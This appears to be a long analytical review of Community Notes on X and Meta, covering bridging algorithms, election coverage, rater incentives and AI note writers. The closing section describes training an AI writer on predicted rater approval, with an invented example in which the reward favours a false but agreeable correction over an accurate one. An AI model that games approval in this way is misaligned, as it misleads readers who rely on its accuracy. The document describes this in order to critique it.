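Bouchaud and Ramaciotti themselves suggest that part of the gap may instead arise because the algorithm is more lenient toward notes on other subjects. Most notes are about politics, so a rater's factor mainly reflects political views. Suppose a note disputes a claim about a football match, and the people who rate it support the same club but vote for different parties. The algorithm treats their approval as agreement across a divide, even though they were not divided about football.

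Political notes may also be worse. Contributors tend to write notes on their opponents' posts, and some of those notes are probably arguments rather than corrections. Consistent with this, the word "opinion" was unusually common in unpublished notes in the United States, Britain and France. Disagreement almost certainly accounts for part of the gap, because the model's structure predicts it, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures can't show how much. That would require comparing equally accurate and well-sourced notes on divisive and ordinary subjects, which they did not do.

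### Bridging within a subject

The same problem can occur when a feed ranks links or posts. In a separate 2024 study, Milli and colleagues used data on 70 million Facebook URLs to examine what bridging would promote. Simple bridging raised the quality of the sources but demoted controversial topics. Their remedy was to apply bridging within topics, ranking items about abortion, for example, against each other.

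An invented example shows the difference. Four links compete for a place in a feed that ranks them by the lower group's approval rate.

| Link | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening guide | 80% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Gardening advertisement | 60% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Abortion law explainer | 45% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Abortion polemic | 85% | 5% | 0.05 |

If the platform ranks all four together, both gardening links come first, and the explainer ranks below an advertisement. If it ranks each subject separately, the guide and the explainer each come first in their subject, and the polemic still comes last. The platform then has to decide how much space to give each subject, for example based on what the reader usually follows. Bridging can't make that decision, and a company that wanted a quiet feed could still give abortion no space.

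Community Notes would be harder to change in this way because notes do not compete for places; each has to reach a fixed threshold. X could instead publish the best tenth of the notes on each subject, which would produce more corrections about elections and wars. But some of these notes would have little support from one side, and cross-party support is that side's main reason to trust a note. If most notes on a subject were poor, the best tenth might include poor ones. X would also have to sort notes by subject, whereas the current algorithm uses only ratings.

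### The 2026 midterm elections

NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sources, looked for posts on X that spread false claims about the American midterms of 3 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 of these posts carried crowd fact-checking notes, and NewsGuard reported on 21 October that X had failed to flag 93.1%. These figures imply a sample of about 188 posts.

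One of the false claims was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Anyone can check this against the law, so the failures were not limited to matters of opinion. Musk had spread at least four of the false claims himself, and none of his posts had a note. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that the posts for 23 of the study's 27 claims went unflagged, which would mean that all 13 notes were about the other four.

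The Straits Times does not explain how NewsGuard chose its posts, and a sample of the most viral falsehoods could give a very different rate from a random sample of false posts. The 93.1% figure also doesn't distinguish between posts whose proposed notes failed and posts for which contributors had never written any. The 6.9% of posts that did have notes matches the 6.9% publication rate for election notes in 2024 only by coincidence, since one figure counts posts and the other counts notes. NewsGuard's result is good evidence that many election falsehoods had no visible correction two weeks before the vote, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

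Meta's notes did cover politics. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as being about American politics. Mantzarlis agreed with the model in 90% of the cases he checked by hand.

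Some of the notes corrected politicians, which Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to do. In that respect, the agreement rule left fewer subjects unanswered than the programme it replaced. However, Mantzarlis found that many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts, so a note can evidently win approval from people who usually disagree even if it corrects nothing.

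It isn't clear whether a quarter is high or low, because nobody outside Meta knows how many political notes contributors proposed. The Oversight Board understood Meta to have promised data comparable to X's, including the full text and ratings of notes. When Mantzarlis wrote, Meta was publishing only a page with about 40 notes from the previous day, and he had to collect his sample from a data feed behind that page. Until Meta releases the rejected notes, outsiders can't check whether political notes are rejected more often on its platforms too.

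### Crises, elections and divided countries

In 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board answered on 26 March 2026. It had little data on Meta's system, so it relied mostly on research about X, and it did not judge how well notes had worked in the United States.

The Board firmly advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries going through a crisis or a protracted conflict, because a false rumour can lead to violence before contributors have written and rated a correction. As evidence, it cited an analysis of five prominent X accounts that pushed false information during the 2024 riots after the killings in Southport, England. The accounts drew over 430 million views. Of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots, one received a note. Presumably not all of these posts were false, so 99.9%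 would overstate the failure rate, but the analysis suggests that notes did very little during the riots.

The Board was more permissive about elections. It thought notes could help voters where the press is free and civil society is strong. Elsewhere it urged caution and said Meta should not launch notes before or during a major election if the company's own tests found the safeguards inadequate. The Board recommended "extreme caution" in countries where violence follows several overlapping divisions, such as religion, caste and language. An algorithm that models only one line of disagreement may bridge a minor divide and miss the dangerous one. Meta could start with countries similar to those it already has data on, or build a version that handles several divisions at once.

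The Board also told Meta to give more weight to harm that notes might cause, such as exposing a contributor to government reprisals, than to harm they fail to prevent, such as an election rumour spreading without a note. This priority makes sense when a company is deciding whether to add notes to existing protections, but less so if notes are replacing fact-checkers, because the missing corrections then result from the launch. The Board saw this difficulty and doubted that notes could be Meta's main defence against misinformation.

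In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), a response updated on 5 June, Meta said it was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation. It promised to consider the Board's criteria, which might mean delaying a launch during an election, and to keep the Board informed, but it did not commit to excluding any country. The Board had asked for a report every six months on how Meta applied the criteria to each country. Meta said only that it would discuss the form and content of such reports as the expansion developed.

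In September, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela, Nicaragua, Colombia and Mexico. On 10 September, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that the Board's risk factors "certainly exist" in some of these countries and that the first report on Meta's criteria had not arrived. They asked Meta to review the U.S. results before expanding and not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

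The tests themselves carry little of the risk the Board described. Mündges points out that users will not see any notes during them and that independent fact-checking will continue for now. He objects that Meta hasn't said what publication rate, speed or coverage would count as success. Without such a standard, a system that published no notes on a country's most contested subjects could still pass.

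### What published notes achieve

The notes that do appear are mostly accurate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, which is reassuring because vaccines are divisive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research that found high agreement between published notes and professional fact-checkers. The Oversight Board mentions other studies in which crowds were less accurate than professionals, so the two may not be equally reliable on every subject.

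Notes also slow the spread of misleading posts. Studies cited in *Needs More Ratings* found that notes reduced resharing by 45–62%, a larger effect than the 25–34% reduction in likes and retweets in Twitter's early experiment. But notes arrive late, which limits this benefit. If 80% of the resharing has already happened, a note that halves the rest reduces the total by only 10%. This may be why research on the wider launch of Community Notes found limited effects on overall engagement with misinformation.

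Research cited in *Needs More Ratings* found that people considered notes more trustworthy than warning labels without context, largely because notes explain what is wrong with a post. Twitter's early survey found that notes chosen by bridging also appeal to both parties. A platform that published more one-sided notes to cover unanswered subjects could lose some of this trust.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that Community Notes flagged Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'. Since a published note needs support from raters on both sides, hostility from Democratic raters alone cannot explain this result. The finding is evidence against false balance, which critics sometimes worry an agreement rule will produce by correcting both parties equally often even if one spreads more falsehoods.

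Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern. Among American posts with at least one proposed note, 12.9% of those by right-leaning authors had a published note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning authors. Right-leaning authors also wrote 58% of these posts, so about twice as many posts from the right as from the left had a published note.

This calculation leaves out deleted posts. If left-leaning authors more often deleted a post after a note appeared, the real difference would be smaller, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn against treating their figures as proof that X corrects the right more often. The results are still hard to reconcile with a system that forces equal outcomes for the two sides, but they do not show that it catches the same proportion of each side's false claims.

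### Publishing by precedent

*Needs More Ratings* proposes a way to release notes that are waiting only for more ratings. Under its rule, a platform publishes a new note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence the platform had when it published earlier ones. Each note has four numbers for each side of the viewpoint line: the amount of support, the amount of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. Support and opposition are measured relative to how generous each rater usually is, and each person's contribution is capped.

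To qualify, a note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as five earlier notes did when X decided to publish them. If those five had no more than 10 units of support and no less than 2 units of opposition on each side, a new note with 11 units of support and 1 of opposition on each side would pass, provided it also had enough ratings of each kind. The rule rejects the new note if any note that X rated "Not Helpful" did at least as well on all eight numbers. The new note also needs support equal to at least about eight typical ratings, and it must still qualify after one more strongly negative rating on either side.

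Under X's core model, a mildly favourable rating can count against a note. That can't happen under this rule, because extra support never makes a note's eight numbers worse. The rule also lets a platform justify each decision by naming the earlier notes that had weaker evidence.

The paper tests the rule by replaying X's public data in the order the ratings arrived. It uses notes written before 10 November 2025 as precedents and applies the rule to the 857,256 notes that followed. To compare quality, it uses ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, because people who choose which notes to rate may already have strong views on the subject.

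| Published by | Notes | "Helpful" share among randomly sampled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| The precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The rule recovered 75.4% of the notes that X published. If X kept its own decisions and added the rule's, it would publish 39.2% more notes, and the publication rate for the period would rise from 10.7% to 14.9%. For notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, after allowing for X's processing time and waiting period. This gain is modest because the typical note appears about 15 hours after the post. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because X takes a very long time to publish some notes.

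The extra notes score about as well as those that only X publishes, but worse than X's published notes as a whole, which score 90.8%. The rule also decides early, and about a third (34.1%) of the extra notes it published before their status locked would no longer have qualified when it locked. Rechecking every extra note until its status locked would reduce the additions to 22,351 and raise their score to 91.0%. All these scores measure how helpful raters found the notes, not how accurate the notes were.

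The rule would probably do little for the most divisive subjects. In the median note that it adds, only 6.4% of ratings are "Not Helpful", compared with 15.0% in the median note that X publishes and the rule would not. On its own, the rule would favour less contested notes than X does now, because a note with strong opposition from one side can't match precedents that had less opposition. *Needs More Ratings* gives no results by subject, so it is unclear how many of the 35,945 extra notes concern elections or wars.

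A replay also can't show how people would react. A note that appears earlier reaches more readers, including critics who might rate it down, and contributors might rate differently once they knew the rule. In simulated attacks, a single established account could remove 5.6% of the targeted notes when the rule supplemented X's core model, compared with 24.4% under the core model alone. But five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of targeted unpublished notes published, up from 4.0%. A stricter version, which requires a note to qualify even without one of its supporting ratings, reduces this to 11.9% but adds only 19,927 notes.

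## Does rewarding agreement make contributors conform?

X uses agreement in two separate ways. Bridging uses it to decide which notes appear, and does not penalize a rater who disagrees with everyone else. X also judges raters by whether their past ratings matched the status that notes eventually reached. Contributors who often disagree with the outcome can lose influence over notes or the right to write them. A platform could keep bridging without judging its raters this way.

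*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice "consensus-based auditing" and argues that it leads raters on the minority side of the viewpoint line to rate more like the majority. If so, ratings on X are becoming more alike, and bridging also suffers because the algorithm relies on honest disagreement to estimate people's viewpoints.

### How X scores its contributors

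In September 2022 Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact of zero and could write notes once their score reached five. The score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later reaches. It falls when the rating is the opposite of that status, according to the guide quoted by Social Media Today. Ratings on notes that never reach a status do not change the score.

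Writing Impact does the same for authors, rising when their notes end up "Helpful" and falling when they end up "Not Helpful". Writers lose the ability to submit notes if at least three of their last five were "Not Helpful". Regaining it can take more work than earning it did. Birdwatch Archive's *Enrollment Status Change* (2024) records a contributor who lost access in April 2024 and regained it seven weeks later, and it lists the number of successful ratings needed as 23.

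These rules have changed little. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same threshold of five and adds that X alerts writers with high Writing Impact when enough users request a note. Bertani and colleagues, who consulted X's guide in November 2026, also describe Rating Impact as a condition for writing.

A less visible rule, the 66% agreement filter from the 2022 algorithm, decides whose ratings count at all. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula for the score it uses:

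rater helpfulness = (matching ratings − 10 × "Helpful" ratings on abusive notes) / all eligible ratings

A rater with 15 matches in 20 eligible ratings scores 0.75 and passes. A single "Helpful" on a note that other raters overwhelmingly consider harassment lowers the score to 0.25, and that rater's ratings drop out of the final scoring round. A rating is eligible only if it is made within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note has a status, so raters can't copy a published result but can try to predict it.

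Contributors have to predict the bridging outcome, which can differ from the majority's opinion. Even partisans in the majority lose points if they approve a one-sided note that ends up "Not Helpful". So in principle, the scores should pull both sides toward the centre.

### What changed after September 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues used public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to reconstruct everyone's viewpoint factor week by week. They compared the weeks before and after 1 October 2022, the date by which they judged the new rule had begun to take effect. "Minority" here means only the side of the viewpoint line with fewer raters.

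| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' mean distance from zero | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

For the correlation, they followed 1,202 users active both before and after the cutoff. They multiplied each rater's factor by the note's factor and checked how closely the ranking of these products matched the ranking of the ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings always rose with shared viewpoint. When they randomly reassigned ratings to the two periods, the correlation very rarely fell as much as it had in the real data (p = 0.004).

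This is stronger evidence than the fall in minority raters' average distance from zero, because the reported intervals around those two averages are wide (±0.177 and ±0.215) and overlap heavily.

Minority raters also changed what they rated. Among 1,052 contributors active before the rule, the share of minority raters' activity that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Their total number of ratings did not fall, so they were choosing different notes. This makes sense under the scoring rule, because a contested note will probably never reach a status, and ratings on a note without a status earn them nothing.

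Published notes shifted in the same direction. The share of posts whose first note became "Helpful" rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial subjects and from 6.2% to 19.9% on others. Both shares rose partly because Twitter had relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time. The gap between the two shares widened by roughly nine percentage points in the first 12 weeks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 16.

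The subject labels behind that comparison are rough. The main classification counted arguments about the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial but climate change as uncontroversial, and it assigned no subject to 64% of notes. It agreed with either of two language-model classifiers on the subject only about 11% of the time. Still, all three methods produced a similar gap.

### The trade-off in the model

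To explain these changes, Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater who wants to report an honest opinion but also wants to match the expected outcome. The rater loses something for each kind of mismatch, in proportion to the square of the distance. The best report is then a weighted average:

report = w × private opinion + (1 − w) × expected outcome

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the rater cares about honesty relative to the penalty. In this example, a rater privately values a note at 0.1 but expects it to end up at 0.9. X accepts only ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the last column shows the nearest available rating.

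| Weight on private opinion | Best report | Nearest rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | Not Helpful |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | Not Helpful |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Somewhat Helpful |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | Helpful |

With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.08 for reporting 0.5. Because the penalties are squared, a compromise incurs a smaller penalty than either full honesty or full conformity.

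This behaviour also distorts the viewpoint factors. If the expected outcome favours neither side, the estimated factor is the true factor multiplied by the average weight. An average weight of 0.79 would reduce 0.522 to 0.413.

If the expected outcome leans toward the majority, everyone's estimated factor also shifts that way. For example, suppose the majority side is negative, true factors are multiplied by 0.8, and the shift is −0.06. A minority rater whose true factor is 0.5 then appears at 0.34. One whose true factor is 0.05 appears at −0.02 and is counted in the majority, so the minority looks smaller even though nobody has changed their mind.

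Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if raters are honest, the algorithm recovers each note's true helpfulness as ratings accumulate. If raters give weight to the expected outcome, the intercept, which is the algorithm's estimate of helpfulness, converges to the wrong value for at least some notes, and more ratings of the same kind do not correct it.

The model's assumption that the pressure to conform grows with controversy fits X's rules poorly. Raters aren't penalized for dissenting on a deadlocked note, so the pressure should be greatest where they expect a clear result. Under these rules, raters have a better reason to avoid controversial notes than to rate them dishonestly.

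The rise in prediction error also fits the theory poorly. In the model, a rater who gives 20% of the weight to the expected outcome gives 20% less to their own random variation, so their ratings should usually become easier to predict. The ratings would become noisier only if the rater's forecasts of the outcome were more than three times as erratic as their opinions. An influx of unfamiliar raters and subjects explains the rise at least as well.

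### Other changes in the same months

Twitter announced the rule as part of an expansion in which it would admit larger groups of contributors and show notes to more people. Poynter (2022) reported that notes became public for American users in early October. By the end of December, Musk had bought the company, the midterm elections had taken place and notes had launched worldwide. Any of these events could have changed who rated notes or what the notes were about.

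Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to separate changes in contributors' behaviour from changes in membership by comparing early users, who were active before October, with new users, who joined between October and January. They compared each person's first factor after 1 October with their first after 1 January. On average, early users moved 0.049 toward the majority side, while new users moved 0.003 away from it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

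This comparison makes it hard to argue that newcomers simply diluted an otherwise unchanged group. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the early users, who were the ones who shifted, were exempt from the writing threshold until 11 days before the second measurement. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes the Community Notes account as saying on 21 December 2022 that the September requirement had covered new contributors and that it was now "retroactively requiring" everyone to meet it.

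Conformity could still explain this if newcomers had adapted their ratings from the day they joined, leaving no later shift to measure. Early users might also have had other reasons to care about their scores, since the filter on raters already applied to them before October. If the filter was enough to make them conform, the "before" period is not a clean baseline.

The movement is also ambiguous. About 69% of early users started on the majority side, where factors are negative, so the group's average would have risen if both sides had moved toward zero. It fell, so either many minority raters crossed over or the whole group shifted.

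The algorithm could have produced this kind of shift even if early users did not change how they rated. It has no fixed zero point, and its penalties pull the factors toward being centred near zero. About half of the new users were on the minority side, compared with 31% of early users, so their arrival could have pushed everyone else's estimates toward the majority. New users would show less of this drift because many joined partway through the three months. The result also depends on the software, as the minority share among early users fell by 6.6 percentage points with X's 2022 code but by 3.0 points with part of its 2025 code.

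Alimohammadi and colleagues also tested for a sudden change at the cutoff, using nine weeks of data on each side. A measure of how clearly raters divide into two camps dropped by 0.022 (p = 0.003), beyond any steady trend. This is their best evidence against the objection that polarization was already falling. However, the test can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the public launch, which came within days of the cutoff and could have brought in raters whose short histories placed them near zero.

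### Polarization was already falling

Ratings had started to become less partisan six months earlier. Bertani and colleagues compared the last eight months of majority rule with the first seven months of bridging, which began in March 2022. They fitted the same model to both periods, so the change in X's algorithm could not by itself alter their estimates. From March onward, the two camps gradually became less distinct, for both raters and notes.

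They also examined who approved of whose notes, without using viewpoint factors. They recorded a positive or negative tie from a rater to an author when the rater's judgements of that author's notes leaned clearly one way. "Alignment" measures how closely these ties divide contributors into two camps, with positive ties within each camp and negative ties between them. A score of 0 is what randomly placed positive and negative ties would give, and 1 is a perfect split. Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative ties rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors became more critical, but their criticism followed the party divide less closely.

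Both changes were larger among contributors who took part in both periods. Their alignment fell to 0.620 and their negative ties rose to 44.6%, so newcomers don't explain the result.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that Rating Impact may explain the extra negativity, because finding an obvious flaw in a note takes less effort than checking that its sources support it. But Twitter announced the writing threshold in September 2022, the last month they studied, so this explanation doesn't fit most of their data. The older filter on raters could have created a similar incentive.

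The researchers acknowledge that their study can't establish cause. Contributors saw a banner explaining that majority rule no longer applied, which could plausibly have changed how they rated. But according to Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch*, the company also began letting a random group of American users see and rate notes that month. The number of raters rose from 6,155 to 12,813. Only 2,171 of the later group passed the filters, including the one for agreement, so the published decline describes a selected group of raters.

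Together, the two papers provide good evidence that rating became less partisan during 2022, but much weaker evidence that Rating Impact caused the change, because partisanship began falling before the rule existed.

### Better judgment or conformity?

Bertani and colleagues see less polarized ratings as a sign that bridging may be working, while Alimohammadi and colleagues see them as a sign that minority raters are hiding their opinions. If a contributor used to reject every correction of her own party's politicians and now approves some of them, the rating data can't show whether she has started checking the sources or has learned which notes usually pass.

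In the model in *Auditing the Auditors*, a rater's partisan reaction is part of their honest opinion, so any weakening of it counts as distortion. This gives the original ratings too much credit. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that partisanship often predicted contributors' judgements better than the content did, so reducing its influence could make the ratings more informative.

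Conformity does harm when people stop contributing their own information. If 101 people independently judge notes, each correctly 70% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If 90 of them instead follow a shared guess about the outcome that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though the vote looks more unanimous.

Researchers could help separate the two explanations by measuring raters' accuracy on notes whose expected outcome is wrong. Experts could assess a sample of notes without seeing how X had rated them, and researchers could then select accurate notes that looked likely to fail and inaccurate ones that looked likely to pass. Raters whose judgement was improving would increasingly side with the experts on these notes, while conformists would side with the expected outcome.

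Bertani and colleagues asked outside evaluators to judge 160 notes, 80 from before the switch and 80 from after it, with ten people judging each note. They scored each note by subtracting the percentage who found it unhelpful from the percentage who found it helpful. The average score was 15.5 before the switch and 28.8 after it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The scores also measure the quality of the notes people wrote, so they provide little evidence about whether raters judged notes more accurately.

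X's threshold for writing notes offers another test. A contributor with a Rating Impact of four, just below the threshold, has more to gain from a correct prediction than one with a score of 40. If people rate cautiously until they can write notes and then return to partisan rating, the incentive was driving their caution, because better judgement should have lasted after they crossed the threshold.

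The retroactive change of December 2022 would allow a cleaner comparison than the October cutoff. Early contributors who already had a Rating Impact of five, or a Writing Impact of one, kept their writing access, while the rest had to earn it. Researchers could compare people just above and just below those scores in the following weeks, when both groups faced the same news and new owner. X could go further by removing the agreement requirement for a random group of contributors.

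### Weighting raters by consistency

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose rewarding consistency instead of agreement. Their method first fits the usual model and calculates each rater's residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted ratings. It then refits the model, weighting each rater by one divided by the variance of those residuals. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and a weight of 25, while one whose ratings typically differ by 0.4 has a weight of about 6.

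The prediction already accounts for each rater's viewpoint, so a minority rater can disagree with most published outcomes and keep full influence, as long as the disagreement is consistent. Under X's filter, the same rater could fall below the 66% threshold and be excluded.

They tested the method on ratings from mid-2023 to June 2024, using each week's model to predict the following week's ratings. The average absolute error was 5.73% lower than under the standard model, and the median was 27.99% lower. This gap suggests that the method mainly improved predictions that were already fairly close and reduced the largest errors much less. The test measures how well the model predicts ratings, so it can't show whether the notes published under the method would be more accurate.

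Weighting raters by consistency also has a drawback, because party-line voting is very consistent. Suppose one rater always approves of their own side's notes and rejects the other side's, and the model predicts these ratings to within 0.1. The variance is 0.01, and the weight, its inverse, is 100. A second rater reads the sources and departs from the party line on one note in five. The model predicts 0.8 for notes from this rater's side and 0.2 for the rest, so the variance is 0.16 and the weight is 6.25. The strict partisan has 16 times the influence, although the second rater's departures are more useful evidence for bridging.

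Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that no other fixed set of rater weights estimates note helpfulness more precisely than theirs, but the proof assumes honest ratings. They leave open how contributors would respond to the consistency rule. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), which weights raters by quality in a different way, warns that any reputation based on rater quality gives people a reason to manipulate it. Contributors could gain influence under the consistency rule by making their ratings more predictable.

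## What happens when AI systems write for agreement?

People who write Community Notes learn by trial and error what raters accept. An AI note writer, an automated account that drafts notes for human contributors to rate, can learn this from millions of past ratings and apply it to hundreds of posts a day. X admitted the first such account to Community Notes on 2 September 2025, and by June 2026 AI accounts were writing more than half of all published notes.

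Human raters still decide which notes appear. But an AI system built to satisfy them may write whatever wins approval most easily, which may not be the most accurate or useful correction.

### Admission tests and quotas

Anyone can apply to run an AI note writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) set out the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes for X's parent company, so their account of the system is the best informed but not independent.

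A new account first submits trial notes, and X's software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third test uses a model called ClaimOpinion to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

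None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note, and ClaimOpinion was trained on raters' past judgements. The tests are also not very demanding. Of 65 accounts that started the process, only five failed the ClaimOpinion checks. Another 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

Once admitted, a writer gets a daily quota that depends on its hit rate:

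hit rate = (published notes − "Not Helpful" notes) / all notes submitted

The calculation covers recent notes and mostly leaves out those that few people rated. The quota rises steeply with success.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Successful writers also get more posts to choose from. A new writer's feed has about 430 posts a day, all of which several users have requested a note on. The largest feed has about 24,000 posts a day, but it is open only to writers whose published notes in the last 90 days outnumber their "Not Helpful" ones by at least 100.

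These rules protect raters from a flood of poor notes, but they also reward writers for avoiding divisive subjects. Suppose a writer covers only American elections, and X publishes 6.9% of its notes, the rate for such notes in 2024, and rates 1.9% "Not Helpful". That gives it a hit rate of 5%, so it can submit 15 notes a day. A writer that covers only scams, a subject on which X has published 39.0% of American notes, could probably submit 500. The publication rates predate AI writers, and a good AI writer might do better on elections, but the incentive would be the same.

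Some people accept a low helpfulness rating for the AI writers they build. For example, Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* is a log of a bot he built to fact-check political misinformation. The bot declines most posts, and he expects its rating to be low.

### X's own writer

The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X. It runs on several accounts and, according to Miller and colleagues, has the same access and quotas as any outside writer. At almost every stage, it uses predictions of what raters will approve.

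A model first estimates which posts are likely to end up with a published note and discards most of the others. Two language models then research the remaining posts: a general version of Grok, X's chatbot, and CN Grok, which has had extra training on Community Notes data. Each can draft up to three notes per post, or decline if the post isn't misleading or it can't find good sources. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model.

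More filters follow. One predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful, and another compares it with the writer's 100 most recent published notes and 100 most recent failures. For posts with pictures or video, a third checks screenshots of the cited sources. This filter does test evidence, and it is strict. To support a claim that a photograph is out of context, the source must show exactly the same photograph. After submission, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

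In June 2026 the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. X published the Community Writer's notes on 946.

Before the first filter, the largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human had written a published note. Afterwards it contained 55.8%, so the filter discarded about a quarter of those the feed had contained. Miller and colleagues do not break this loss down by subject. Deletion could add to the loss, because a note that gets a few hostile ratings early may disappear before its supporters see it.

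### The AI share of published notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, covers the system's first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, which made up 7.4% of all proposed notes and 13.9% of published ones.

The share then rose quickly. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones. Its notes received 55% of views of published notes.

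Indicator wrote in May that the power to correct posts was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In October, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reported that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the programme, which makes the company the largest author of Community Notes.

X still needs raters' approval to publish these notes, but it now chooses which posts its writer addresses, which sources the notes cite and the wording. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told Indicator that the growing number of published AI notes shows that people value them.

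### Do raters prefer AI notes?

In Purnell's data, X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that ended up either published or rated "Not Helpful", 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were published. The second comparison excludes notes that never received a verdict, so a writer can raise its percentage by deleting notes that are about to be rated "Not Helpful".

Much of the difference in publication rates may come from the choice of posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes. The human rate on these posts was about twice the general human rate in Purnell's study, which suggests that any note has a better chance of being published on the posts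 available to AI writers.

Li and Bakker's AI writer had a timing disadvantage. X made posts available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts that had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the algorithm holds back notes with few ratings.

To get around this, Li and Bakker compared individual ratings. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI notes higher than human ones, but by very different amounts. In one version of their model, the advantage was about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among left-leaning and neutral raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When they recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

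Raters described the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced than human notes. The advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. In Purnell's study, the most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. These results show that raters like competent AI notes at least as much as human ones, but not how often the notes are right.

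### Training on predicted ratings

A developer can also train a language model directly on agreement. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model learns from past ratings to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a new note. Software combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, which is used as the reward for the model that writes the notes. Training makes that model more likely to write the kinds of note that score highly.

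An invented example shows how this could go wrong. A post claims that a city halved its police budget and that crime then doubled. In fact the budget fell by 4% and crime fell slightly. The writing model produces three drafts:

- Draft A corrects both claims.
- Draft B corrects the budget figure and leaves out crime.
- Draft C corrects the budget figure but says that crime rose by 10%, citing an official table for the wrong year.

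This example simplifies the arithmetic by splitting the simulated raters equally between +0.5 and −0.5 on the viewpoint line and ignoring the penalties. The intercept is then the two sides' average approval minus 0.34, the allowance for general generosity used in earlier examples.

| Draft | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 0.335 |
| B | 85% | 70% | 0.435 |
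| C | 85% | 85% | 0.510 |

The average reward is about 0.427. A common training method makes drafts with above-average rewards more likely and drafts with below-average rewards less likely. Here it would discourage draft A, which is complete and accurate, and most strongly encourage draft C, which is false. Draft C pleases the right by conceding part of the post's point, and it includes an official-looking source. If another check caught the error in draft C, training would still favour the cautious draft B over draft A.

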